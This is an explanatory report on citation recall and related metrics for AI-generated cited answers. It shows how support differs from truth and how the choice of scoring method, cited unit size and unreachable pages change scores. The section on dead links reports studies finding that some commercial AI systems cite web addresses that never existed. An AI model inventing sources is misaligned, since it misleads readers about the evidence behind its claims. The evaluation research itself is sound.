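# Citation recall as a measure of factual accuracy in cited long-form answers

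## What a citation check establishes

Citation recall is a score for AI systems that write long answers to questions and cite web pages or other documents. It is the share of statements needing a citation that the cited sources fully support. Because a statement's support is different from its truth, the score can be higher or lower than the share of statements that are true, though people who build and compare these systems often treat it as a measure of how much of an answer is true.

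A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes from patterns it learned in training, so on its own it gives readers no way to trace a statement to a source. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents relevant to the question and the model writes its answer from them. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers, that a standard system of this type needs a further mechanism to link its text to the documents. Adding one produces an attributed answer, which is a generated answer whose statements cite sources. Some systems instead write the answer first and then search for sources that fit it. The most elaborate systems of this kind are deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long cited report.

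Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) write in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* that users can easily verify a cited claim, and that a model that keeps to its cited passages may make fewer factual errors. Only the second of these hoped-for benefits concerns truth, because a reader can check a citation whether or not the statement is true.

### Why evaluators check support

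Factual accuracy is the share of statements that are true, whatever they cite. The direct way to measure it is to check each statement against everything known on the subject. For long answers this is slow and, more surprisingly, unreliable. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked doctoral students to check reports that deep research agents had written on questions from the students' own specialties. A hard claim could take hours to check and a report could contain hundreds of claims, so the students worked on a sample. The researchers hid some claims in the sample whose status they already knew, most of which contained a planted error.

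Working alone, the students correctly judged 60.8% of the 143 hidden claims. Planted errors appeared in 120 of those claims, so the students must have missed a planted error in at least 33 of their roughly 56 wrong verdicts. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three more rounds, in which they reviewed AI checkers' verdicts and reasons. The finished collection of 944 claims from 20 reports took more than 400 hours of expert time, or about 25 minutes per claim.

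Checking whether sources support an answer takes much less work than checking whether the answer is true. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) paid crowd workers a dollar to assess one cited answer, which took about four minutes on average, including rating its fluency and usefulness. Chat answers from 2023 are shorter and simpler than research reports, so the comparison is inexact. But even if the answers were matched, a support check would end once the judge (the person or model that decides whether a source supports a statement) had read the cited pages, while a truth check would have no natural end because another document could always overturn the verdict.

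Truth checks also rely on documents. Huang and his co-workers accept a sentence when at least one source supports all of it and no equally or more credible source contradicts any part. A truth check adds a search for other evidence to a support check, and that search takes most of the effort.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of support, in a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). Suppose a system produces a statement *s* along with a set *P* of passages from some collection, such as a paragraph of a web page. Then *s* is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The hearer interprets *s* relative to a time, because the truth of a sentence such as "George Harrison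 died over 15 years ago" depends on the date.

Rashkin and colleagues' main example is a short conversation about George Harrison. A user asks for his first solo album, and the system answers that it was "Wonderwall Music", released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was at the time, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". A judge can't test that reply on its own because "he" could be anyone. Even "George Harrison was 25 years old" is not enough, because it leaves out when. The judge therefore has to use the conversation to restore the full meaning, that Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out, and test that instead. Rashkin and colleagues call such a paraphrase an *explicature*, a term from linguistics. A reader can understand it without the conversation, and it is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original reply.

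The source in the example is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of the album's release. It doesn't state his age, but a hearer can work it out and would agree that, according to the paragraph, he was 25, so the statement passes. A source therefore also supports statements that follow from it by ordinary reasoning.

A citation check does not accept plausible details that the cited document leaves out. In one worked example for annotators, an answer says the New York subway opened in "late 1904" and cites a document that gives only the year. The answer fails even though it is true, because the subway opened in October 1904 but the document doesn't give the month or season.

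Annotators may use the conversation, but not the source, as context for understanding an answer. They first see the answer with the source hidden and say whether they can understand it, and only then see the source. The researchers found this order crucial for keeping annotators strict, because people tend to forgive a vague sentence when the source can fill the gaps.

The procedure does not test whether *s* is true. If the Wikipedia paragraph had misprinted Harrison's year of birth as 1941, the reply "27" would pass and the correct reply "25" would fail. Rashkin and her co-authors intended this. They decline to judge absolute factuality, and hold that anyone who wants to do so would need other measures alongside AIS, such as a rating of source quality. They take the source as given and assume that a working system may select its sources for trustworthiness. They instruct annotators to disregard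 whether the source is correct, adding that this is important and belongs to a separate task.

In their discussion, they describe verification against a known source as "necessary but not sufficient" for ensuring the quality of generated text. That may be right about quality, but a statement can be true without being supported by a source, as the subway example shows.

### Two readings of the score

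Liu and colleagues based citation recall on this test. They judged whether a hearer would affirm each sentence of an answer "according to" the pages it cites, and defined recall as the proportion of sentences that passed. They called the property they were measuring verifiability, a term from Wikipedia's content policy, which requires the provided sources to fully support every statement. They also wrote that "verifiability is not factuality". Their reason was the practical one already described. Judging truth is difficult for all but the simplest claims, whereas a citation lets users check the source and decide for themselves.

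Their counting rule requires a citation for every statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and a system that leaves obvious statements uncited loses marks. The rule makes sense for measuring whether readers can check what they are told, though it would be a perverse way to measure truth. Verifiability is useful only if readers do the checking. Liu, Zhang and Liang concede that users may not, especially when an answer sounds confident, so they call for separate work on factuality.

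Gao and colleagues used the same idea in an automatic benchmark called ALCE, where an entailment model (a model trained to predict whether one text follows from another) replaces the human judge. They prioritize citation recall over citation precision, the share of citations that contribute support, because recall "entails a well-supported and truthful answer". Taken literally, this is too strong, because a statement can follow from a cited passage and still be false if the passage is false. A few lines later they say, more carefully, that a positive verdict implies that the statement is true based solely on the cited passages.

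The premise was fairly reasonable for two of the three question sets, whose passages came from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It was weaker for the third, which used 899 million passages from a filtered web crawl. It is weaker still for a live search engine, which can return pages that are false, outdated or unsuitable for the question.

ALCE scores correctness separately from citation recall, by checking answers against reference answers. On one set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6 and produced 40.4% of the expected short answers when it wrote from five retrieved passages. When it wrote from memory and a program attached citations afterwards, recall fell to 26.7, but the share of expected answers fell only to 38.3%. These results make it hard to treat a fall in citation recall as a fall in correctness. They don't measure how far citation support differs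 from factual accuracy, because finding the expected answers is closer to coverage (how much of what a good answer should contain is there) than to accuracy.

Some papers still treat citation checks as measures of factual accuracy. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores how well claims align with their cited sources and presents the result as an assessment of factual accuracy. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had a model compare statements in research reports with the pages they cite. They called this comparison "Fact Check" and reported that frontier models reach only 39 to 77% factual accuracy. But the judging model gives a zero when the page contradicts the facts or doesn't contain them, or when the facts are uncertain, so a true statement with the wrong link counts as a factual failure. The reported figure is better called citation accuracy,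 since it is the share of cited statements that their sources support and excludes uncited statements.

Other researchers have objected to this usage. Huang and colleagues argue that citation checking conflates support by a text with support by scientific consensus. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish support from factual correctness in *DeepResearchEval*, and they built a checker that searches the web for evidence on every verifiable statement, cited or not. Schreieder and colleagues recommend that evaluators always assess correctness, whatever else they measure. The objectors are right about the definitions, but how much the confusion matters in practice depends on how far citation recall differs from factual accuracy.

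### The difference between recall and accuracy

Take the statements in an answer that need a citation and ask two things about each: whether its cited sources support it, and whether it is true. Every statement falls into one of four groups. Write *ST* for the share that is supported and true, *SF* for supported but false, *UT* for unsupported but true, and *UF* for unsupported and false. Let *R* be the citation recall and *A* the factual accuracy over the same statements. Then

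*R* = *ST* + *SF*

*A* = *ST* + *UT*

and subtracting one from the other gives

*R* − *A* = *SF* − *UT*.

Statements that are both supported and true count toward both citation recall and accuracy, so they cancel out when the two are compared. Citation recall overestimates accuracy exactly when the share of supported but false statements (*SF*) is larger than the share of unsupported but true ones (*UT*), and underestimates it when *SF* is smaller. This holds even if the judge makes mistakes, provided "supported" means "judged to be supported". A lenient judge who passes a false statement adds to *SF*, and a strict one who fails a true statement adds to *UT*.

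Consider two answers of 20 statements, each with 16 supported.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and true | 13 | 15 |
| Supported but false | 3 | 1 |
| Unsupported but true | 1 | 3 |
| Unsupported and false | 3 | 1 |
| Citation recall | 16/20 = 0.80 | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Factual accuracy | 14/20 = 0.70 | 18/20 = 0.90 |

In Answer 1 the difference is 3/20 − 1/20, so recall overestimates accuracy by 0.10. In Answer 2 the difference is 1/20 − 3/20, so recall underestimates accuracy by 0.10. The two answers have the same citation scores, although Answer 1 has six false statements and Answer 2 has two.

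A citation recall of 0.80 is logically compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 1, since supported statements can be false and unsupported ones true. Any connection between the two numbers therefore depends on facts about the sources, the systems and the judges. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), claims supported by the pages cited or retrieved scored higher on factuality than claims with no such support. For ChatGPT, though, the average was 3.47 for claims supported by their own citation and only slightly lower, 3.33, for claims supported only by a search result that the answer never cited. Citation recall counts these latter claims as unsupported, and the true ones among them add to *UT*. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) also treats a correct answer whose citations fail to support it as distinct from a factual error.

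The relation also implies that a recall of 1 either equals accuracy or overstates it, because no statements are unsupported and *UT* is therefore zero. So as systems cite more completely, supported but false statements matter more to how the score should be read.

Citation recall can equal accuracy even when some supported statements are false. Suppose an answer has 20 statements, of which 16 are supported by their citations. If 2 of the supported statements are false and 2 of the 4 unsupported ones are true, recall and accuracy are both 0.80, but a reader who distrusted only the unsupported statements would miss half of the false ones.

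The analysis so far counts statements one by one. Rashkin and colleagues had their annotators rate each summary as a whole, because two passages that each agree with the source can convey something different when put together, for instance when events appear in the wrong order. Comparing *R* and *A* cannot reveal that kind of fault, because recall and accuracy are both 1 if every sentence of a misleading answer is supported and true.

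## How citation recall and precision are calculated

To calculate citation recall, evaluators split an answer into statements, match each statement with the pages it cites, and have a judge decide whether those pages support it. Methods differ in how many of the pages the judge reads, how much credit a partly supported statement gets, and whether uncited statements count. These choices can change the same answer's score from 0.40 to 0.75.

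An answer of five sentences is enough to show the differences:

- s1 cites page 1, which supports it.
- s2 cites pages 2 and 3, which support it only together.
- s3 cites page 4, which supports part of it.
- s4 cites nothing.
- s5 cites pages 5 and 1, of which only page 1 supports it.

The answer has six citations, because page 1 counts once in s1 and again in s5.

### Human judges

Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one statement and assign to it every citation that occurs inside it. Their crowd workers went through each answer in three steps. They rated its fluency and usefulness with the citations hidden, and then struck out any sentences that needed no citation. (They could not strike out a sentence that had one.) Finally they compared the remaining sentences with the cited pages and gave each citation one of three labels:

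- Full support means that the page backs everything in the sentence.
- Partial support means that the page backs some of the sentence, while other parts are missing from the page or contradict it.
- No support means that the page backs no part of the sentence.

Where a sentence had several citations, the workers also judged whether the pages fully supported it when taken together. Recall depends only on this combined verdict:

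citation recall = (sentences that their cited pages fully support) / (sentences that need a citation)

In the example, s1, s2 and s5 pass, so recall is 3/5, or 0.60. Sentence s3 gets no credit for its supported part, and s4 fails automatically because it has no citation.

Recall on its own would be easy to inflate. As Liu and colleagues point out, an answer that cited every page on the web after each sentence would have high recall. They therefore also calculate precision, which counts citations rather than sentences:

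citation precision = (*T*fs + *T*ps) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of citations in the answer, and *T*fs is the number that fully support their sentence by themselves. *T*ps is the number that partially support their sentence, counted only when the cited pages fully support the sentence together but no single page does. Including *T*ps avoids penalizing a system for combining sources. For example, a sentence on the benefits of cycling might cite one page for the effect on the heart and another for the effect on cholesterol.

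In the example, *T*fs is 2, for the two citations of page 1, and *T*ps is 2, for pages 2 and 3. Page 4 partly supports s3 but doesn't count, because s3 as a whole is unsupported. Page 5 supports nothing. Precision is therefore 4/6, or 0.67.

Liu and colleagues combine the two scores into F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.63 in the example. It is an even poorer guide to accuracy than recall, because it also depends on precision, which can change while the text stays the same. If the system deleted the useless citation of page 5, precision would rise to 4/5 and F1 to 0.69, but the accuracy of the five sentences would not change.

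### An entailment model as judge

ALCE, the benchmark by Gao and colleagues, measures recall with an entailment model called TRUE, which agreed with human judges on recall about 85% of the time. The cited sources are 100-word passages, and a statement may cite at most three. The function φ(*p*, *s*) is 1 if the model predicts that text *p* entails statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. A program joins all the passages a statement cites into one text *C*. The statement's recall is 1 if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average recall of its statements.

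Joining the passages lets s2 pass, since the model sees both of its sources at once. The result for the example is again 3/5.

Precision is harder to automate because the model only answers yes or no, and so cannot recognize partial support. Gao and colleagues tried asking ChatGPT to recognize it, with poor results. They settled on testing what happens when a citation is removed. A citation *c* is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

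(a) φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, so the passage does not support the statement by itself.

(b) φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1, so the other passages support the statement without it.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Precision is the average score over all citations. Neither page 2 nor page 3 supports s2 alone, but both are needed to support it, so each scores 1. Page 5 does not support its statement alone, and the statement's other citations are enough without it, so it is irrelevant and scores 0.

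Page 4 shows why the statement must first have a recall of 1. It is the only source cited for s3 and does not support it, so it meets condition (a). Condition (b) fails because removing page 4 leaves s3 with no source. Without the recall requirement, page 4 would therefore get full credit for a statement it doesn't support. With the requirement, it scores 0 and precision is 4/6, the same as with human judges.

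The two methods give different precision scores when sources overlap. Suppose s2 also cited page 6, which supports the same part of the sentence as page 2. Under the rule for human judges, all three of its citations give useful partial support, so precision rises to 5/7, or 0.71. Under the ALCE rule, pages 2 and 6 are both irrelevant because each can replace the other, so precision falls to 3/7, or 0.43. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test wrongly penalizes some citations of this kind. They did not mean to require the smallest possible set of sources, since human writers often cite several for the same point. Recall is 0.60 under both rules, with or without page 6, so it is the safer score to compare between papers.

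### Half credit and the TREC scores

Strict recall gives a zero to both s3, which has some support, and s4, which has none. Some evaluators instead give half credit to partly supported sentences. In *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026), a benchmark of questions about images, a model scores each sentence 1, 0.5 or 0 against all its cited documents together. Recall is the average of these scores, which for the example is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 1)/5, or 0.70.

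Their version of precision scores each citation separately on the same scale, averages the scores within each sentence, and then averages over sentences. It gives s2 only 0.5 because neither of its pages is enough alone, although Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid penalizing this kind of combination. The formula also divides by the number of citations in a sentence, so it is undefined for s4, which has none. Precision is 0.50 if s4 counts as zero and 0.625 if s4 is excluded.

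The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations of search systems, also gives half credit but checks fewer sources. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how it scored 45 submissions on 36 topics. Full support earns 1 point, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted recall is the total divided by the number of sentences, and weighted precision is the total divided by the number of citations judged. A sentence without a citation automatically scores 0.

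Participants could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and the organizers lacked the resources to have people read them all. They chose to judge one citation per sentence on many topics rather than every citation on a few, so the judges read only the first passage that each sentence cited.

Under this rule, the example scores 1 for s1, 0.5 each for s2 and s3, and 0 for s4 and s5, a total of 2. Recall is 2/5, or 0.40, and precision is 2/4, or 0.50. s2 gets only half credit because the judge isn't given page 3, and s5 gets none because the system happened to list the useless page first. Swapping the two citations in s5 would raise recall to 0.60.

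Checking only one citation per sentence also weakens precision as a check on excessive citing. A system could cite 19 irrelevant passages after a good one without lowering either score. When every sentence has a citation, the two scores have the same denominator and are equal.

Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that the organizers kept the weights and the single-citation rule in the following round. Human assessors scored support on 17 topics, and about half the systems had identical precision and recall. Where the two differ, recall divided by precision gives a rough estimate of the share of sentences that had a citation. One system with a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.31 seems to have left about four sentences in ten uncited.

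Partial support is common enough that its weight affects the score. In the 2024 round, human judges working without AI suggestions made 6,742 judgments, of which 41% were full support, 25% partial and 35% none. Counting only full support gives a score of 0.41, and giving partial support half credit raises it to 0.53.

Half credit probably doesn't bring the score closer to factual accuracy. A sentence should earn 1 if its supported and unsupported parts are both true and 0 if either is false, so half credit is wrong in both cases, though the errors could cancel out over many sentences. A sentence can also earn half credit when its own source contradicts it, because a page that confirms the name in the sentence but gives a different date still provides partial support.

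The table shows the score for each sentence in the example. The last row excludes uncited sentences, so it measures citation accuracy rather than recall.

| Method | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | Score over sentences | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Gao and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Song and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 or 0.625 |
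| TREC 2024 and 2025 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Cited sentences only | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 0.75 | – |

Whether each of the five sentences is true doesn't change from row to row. If all five are true, every method understates accuracy. If page 1 is wrong about both things it is cited for, s1 and s5 are false and accuracy can't exceed 0.60, so half credit and citation accuracy both overstate it.

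### Sentences with several claims

Liu and colleagues chose sentences as their unit because there is no clear linguistic definition of a claim. As a result, a sentence with four claims scores zero even if three of them are supported. A system that writes long sentences can therefore score lower than one that puts the same content into short ones.

Scoring claims instead of sentences can raise or lower recall. Suppose s2 and s3 each contain two claims and the other sentences contain one. The pages then support five of the seven claims, and recall rises from 0.60 to 0.71. But if the uncited s4 contains four claims instead of one, the total is ten and recall falls to 0.50. Splitting sentences into claims raises recall when an answer's faults are confined to parts of long sentences, and lowers it when uncited sentences contain many claims.

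In *WebCiteS*, a collection of Chinese search summaries with citations, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a trained model to split each sentence into smaller claims, but still score the whole sentence. A sentence passes if it contradicts none of its citations and they entail either the sentence itself or all of its claims, so splitting can only help it pass. On summaries that people had edited and supplied with citations, splitting raised the share of supported sentences from 84.8% to 87.3%, mainly because an entailment model often misses support when a sentence draws on several sources.

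### Which sentences need a citation

The denominator of recall depends on which sentences the evaluator excludes. Liu and colleagues exclude only questions to the user and sentences about the system itself, such as a chatbot's remark that it cannot ban books. Gao and colleagues and the TREC organizers count every sentence. The TREC organizers' sample answer about Taylor Swift opens with two general sentences on how her age has affected her relationships. Neither sentence has a citation, so both score zero, even though the rest of the answer gives examples with sources.

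Deng and colleagues noticed that introductory and concluding sentences, such as one saying that papaya can taste bitter for several reasons, often have no citation. They excuse an uncited sentence if the cited sentences in the same answer together entail it. Other uncited sentences don't count as support, because a system could then write the same claim twice without a source and have both sentences excused.

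If s4 were a summary of the other sentences, this rule would remove it and recall would be 3/4. The effect on the edited summaries was small. With splitting already in use, the automatic rule raised the score from 87.3% to 87.4%, and having humans decide which sentences to excuse raised it to 88.2%. Excusing such sentences seems reasonable if the aim is to estimate accuracy. A sentence that follows from true sentences is also true, so giving it a zero adds to the true but unsupported statements that make recall too low.

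### How far back a citation reaches

Writers often put one citation at the end of a passage of several sentences. Liu and colleagues assign such a citation only to the sentence that contains it, so they treat the earlier sentences as uncited. They note that the scope of a citation is often ambiguous and leave the problem for later work.

For some of their scores, Deng and colleagues give a sentence with no citation the nearest citations that follow it, so as not to penalize a model for citing a source once after several sentences based on it. If evaluators applied this rule to strict recall in the example, s4 would receive the citations to pages 5 and 1 from s5. If page 1 also supported s4, recall would rise from 0.60 to 0.80.

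The strict rule wrongly fails sentences whose source a reader could easily find at the end of the paragraph. The generous rule can wrongly credit a model when the next citation happens to support a sentence that the model did not base on that source.

### Trivial statements

Every statement counts equally toward recall, whether or not it matters to the question. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer is that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months. The word "novel" has two citations and the title has three, but "three months", the only thing the user wanted to know, has none.

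Wallat and colleagues warn that averaging over all citations lets these low-value ones distort the score. If the documents confirm that *The Choice* is a novel, a judge who checks phrase by phrase could accept all five citations, and precision would be perfect. Sentence-level recall handles this answer better, because the sentence passes only if the judge finds the three months in one of the cited documents.

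The same problem occurs when the trivial material is in separate sentences. If four cited sentences restate the question and one uncited sentence answers it, recall is 0.80. Factual accuracy has this weakness too, since it is also 0.80 if the only false sentence is the one that answers the question.

### How much text one citation covers

A citation can point to a sentence, a paragraph or a whole page. ALCE uses 100-word passages, while the search engines that Liu and colleagues tested cite entire web pages, which are more likely to contain the necessary evidence. The size of the cited unit is usually set by convention. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much it affects the scores.

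The researchers gave four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, 585 questions along with the full source documents. They divided the documents into numbered units of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences, and the models cited these units as they wrote. Only the divisions changed, not the text. Since citing a larger unit also cites more text, the researchers compared statements only with others that cited a similar total number of sentences.

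An AI judge scored recall as 1, 0.5 or 0 for all the cited units together, and precision as the share of units that contained anything relevant. The resulting F1 was lowest for units of one or two sentences. It peaked at four to eight sentences in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text, and at 16 or 32 sentences in the other four. Moving from the smallest available unit to the best one raised F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%.

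The choice of unit could reverse the ranking of models. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences in total, the smallest model scored 0.54 with two-sentence units, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter model at 0.40 and the 120-billion-parameter model at 0.39. With four-sentence units, both larger models scored higher than the smallest.

Part of this gain arises because a long unit counts as relevant even if only one sentence in it is. For the largest model, precision among those same statements rose from 0.31 with two-sentence units to 0.85 with 16-sentence units. But a statement that cites 16 to 31 sentences in units of 16 can cite only one unit, so a single relevant sentence gives it perfect precision.

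Wang and colleagues reply that recall, which does not depend on the number of units, also peaked below the largest unit size in 15 of 16 combinations. This shows that larger units are not always better and that lenient precision does not fully explain the peak. It doesn't show how much of the improvement from small to medium units is due to that leniency.

Deng and colleagues found a similar effect with a measure equivalent to strict recall. When they halved the maximum length of the passages models could cite, without changing the total text, ChatGPT's score fell from 72.2% to 65.2%. Two smaller models they had trained for the task each lost almost 10 points.

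Answer quality changed little in either study. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, using the unit with the best F1 changed correctness, measured against reference answers, by between −2.3% and +4.4%. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, agreement with the reference summaries fell by less than two points. Neither measure is the same as factual accuracy, but the results make it unlikely that the large changes in citation scores reflected equally large changes in accuracy.

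### Other quantities called citation recall

Some papers use "citation recall" to mean the share of a reference list that a system found. This is the usual meaning of recall in search engine research, but it differs from the meaning in this report.

Deng and colleagues, for example, identify all the documents given to the model that support any part of a sentence. They define citation recall as the share of these documents that the sentence cites. If three documents support s1 and it cites only one, its recall is 1/3, although the sentence has full support. If page 4 is the only document that supports any part of s3, the recall of s3 is 1, although part of the sentence has no support.

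The paper calls the share of fully supported sentences the AIS score and uses "citation recall" for a different measure. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had nearly equal AIS scores, at 75.1% and 75.7%, but their citation recall was 64.8% and 71.4%. A reader who mistook the citation recall figures for the share of fully supported sentences would overestimate the difference between the models.

In *Towards Verifiable Generation*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2023) have systems write short biographies from a knowledge graph instead of documents. A knowledge graph is a database in which each entry links two things by a relation, such as a person and a place of birth. Every question comes with the smallest set of entries needed to answer it, 6.8 on average, and citation recall is the share of that set that the answer cites. This measures coverage of the necessary facts more than support for the answer's sentences.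 Li and colleagues check separately whether each citation fits its sentence, so an answer could cite every necessary entry, misstate all of them, and still have a recall of 1.

### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues developed their procedure for an audit that is still a common reference point, though its figures describe products from February and March 2023. They put 1,450 queries to four search engines that answered in prose with citations. The queries included old Google searches, new questions on Reddit and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam.

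| System | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 70.9 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 70.6 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 18.9 |
| Mean | 51.5 | 74.5 | 57.6 |

The four systems had a mean recall of 51.5%, which means that on average about half of their sentences were supported. None of the four was close to this mean, because YouChat's recall of 11.1% pulled it down. The other three averaged 65.0%. YouChat often gave no citations, so its recall mostly measures how rarely it cited sources and doesn't show that 89% of what it wrote was false.

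F1 does not show most of the differences between the other three systems. Their F1 scores are within about one point of each other, although Bing Chat's recall was 10 points lower than perplexity.ai's and its precision was 17 points higher. The comparison is also uneven because NeevaAI did not answer 22.7% of the queries, while the others answered almost all of them.

Recall varied with the type of question, averaging 63.4% on Google searches that had a short answer in Wikipedia and 44.3% on the essay topics. Liu and colleagues suspected that the systems wrote more unsupported sentences when their searches found no page that answered the question directly. If so, two audits that used different questions could give the same system quite different recall scores.

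## Opening the cited page

So far in the five-sentence example, the judge has been able to read every cited page. When an answer cites the live web, a program first has to download each page and extract its text. If the text is too long for the judging model, the program also has to shorten it. Any of these steps can change the score even if the answer stays the same.

### The FACT procedure

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a procedure of this kind, called FACT, for *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks that specialists wrote in 22 fields. It has four steps:

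1. A language model lists each statement in a report together with the address it cites.
2. Where several statements cite the same address for the same fact, the model keeps only one.
3. A tool called Jina Reader fetches the text of each page.
4. The model decides whether the text gives enough evidence for the statement, yes or no.

For each task, let *N*u be the number of different statement–page pairs and *N*s the number of pairs in which the page supports the statement. FACT reports two figures:

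citation accuracy = average of *N*s / *N*u over all tasks

effective citations = average of *N*s over all tasks

FACT ignores uncited statements, so it does not measure recall. It also tests each page alone, so sentence s2 fails twice even though its two pages together support it. In the five-sentence example, only two of the six sentence-page pairs pass, both involving page 1, so the citation accuracy is 2/6, or 0.33.

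*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) reported a citation accuracy of 90.2% for Perplexity's deep research agent, 81.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent and 78.0% for OpenAI's agent. Revised results lowered these figures to 82.6%, 78.3% and 75.0%. The revised results also give Gemini 165 effective citations per report and Perplexity 31. Dividing these counts by citation accuracy to estimate the totals suggests that a Gemini report contained roughly 46 unsupported pairs and a Perplexity report about 7, even though their accuracy percentages were similar.

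More recent systems do not necessarily score higher. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports FACT figures of 0.47 for an open-source agent running on GPT-5 and 0.41 for one running on Step-3.5-Flash. These are presumably citation accuracies, since reports averaging less than half an effective citation each would be almost useless. The revised benchmark results give 32.9% for what appears to be the same GPT-5 agent, so FACT scores from different runs need careful comparison.

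### Pages that do not load

Suppose page 4 in the five-sentence example does not load. It is the only source for s3, and it supports only part of that sentence. An evaluator who drops s3 from the count gets a recall of 3/4, or 0.75. Counting s3 as unsupported gives the correct figure of 0.60.

If page 1 fails to load instead, both treatments give too low a score. Page 1 supports s1 and s5, so counting them as unsupported leaves s2 as the only supported sentence, and recall falls to 1/5, or 0.20. Dropping s1 raises recall only to 1/4, or 0.25, because the judge can still read page 5, which doesn't support s5, and so marks s5 as unsupported.

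Suppose that *N* statements need a citation. The judge finds support for *S* of them and cannot assess another *U* because a page did not load. If every page had loaded, recall would have been between *S*/*N* and (*S* + *U*)/*N*. Dropping the *U* statements gives *S*/(*N* − *U*), which is correct only if the judge would have found support for the same proportion of them as of the other statements. DeepTRACE, an audit of cited answers, leaves out unreachable pages. Whether this raises or lowers a score depends on why the pages are unreachable.

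Some cited addresses never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested about 23,000 addresses from ten systems whose answers Du and colleagues had collected in 2025. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the addresses returned an error or no connection. The paper classed a dead address as invented if the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. By this test, 3.0% to 13.3% of addresses were invented.

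Rao and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, but gaps in the archive can inflate them. A real page counts as invented if the archive missed it and it has since gone offline.

Another argument is that support scores overestimate reliability if nobody checks whether the sources exist. This is true if the score skips pages that don't open, since an invented page can't support anything, but not if it counts those pages as unsupported.

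Rao and colleagues' results suggest that FACT may skip at least some dead pages. They found that 18.5% of the addresses in the Gemini agent's reports were dead and 81.5% were not, and FACT had given the agent a citation accuracy of 81.4%. If FACT had counted all the dead pages as unsupported, nearly every page that loaded would have had to support its statement to produce that score. The comparison is rough, because some pages may have gone offline between the two checks, and because Rao and colleagues counted addresses while FACT counts statement–page pairs.

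Other pages exist but block automated access. Rao and colleagues ran a second test with three models and 2,177 questions from experts. They took the addresses from the search tools' records, which may include pages that the answers did not cite. Servers blocked 6.6% to 17.0% of the addresses, mostly at academic publishers. When the researchers tried 383 of the blocked pages again in an automated web browser, about 0.3% were dead and 84% still showed a paywall or some other barrier.

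Of the addresses Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited, 17.0% were blocked and 9.4% were dead, so a simple program could not have read about 26% of the pages. If each statement had one source, the support score could vary by about 26 percentage points, depending on how many of the unread pages supported their statements. Dropping those pages would also change the mix of subjects, because 17.4% of the model's addresses in healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

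The agents also run into these obstacles. Yu and colleagues recorded 1,256 failed attempts to read a page while one model worked through four sets of search tasks. Blocking caused 1,127 of the failures, and missing pages caused only 42. The other 87 involved video, images or other content the agent could not read.

Evaluators can avoid much of this trouble by judging statements against copies that the system saved when it read the pages. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* because different crawlers return different text, paywalls block crawlers and pages change. They also use the system's log to remove citations to addresses it never retrieved. This works only when the evaluator has the log, which companies rarely publish. A saved copy also shows what the system read, which may differ from what a reader finds at the link.

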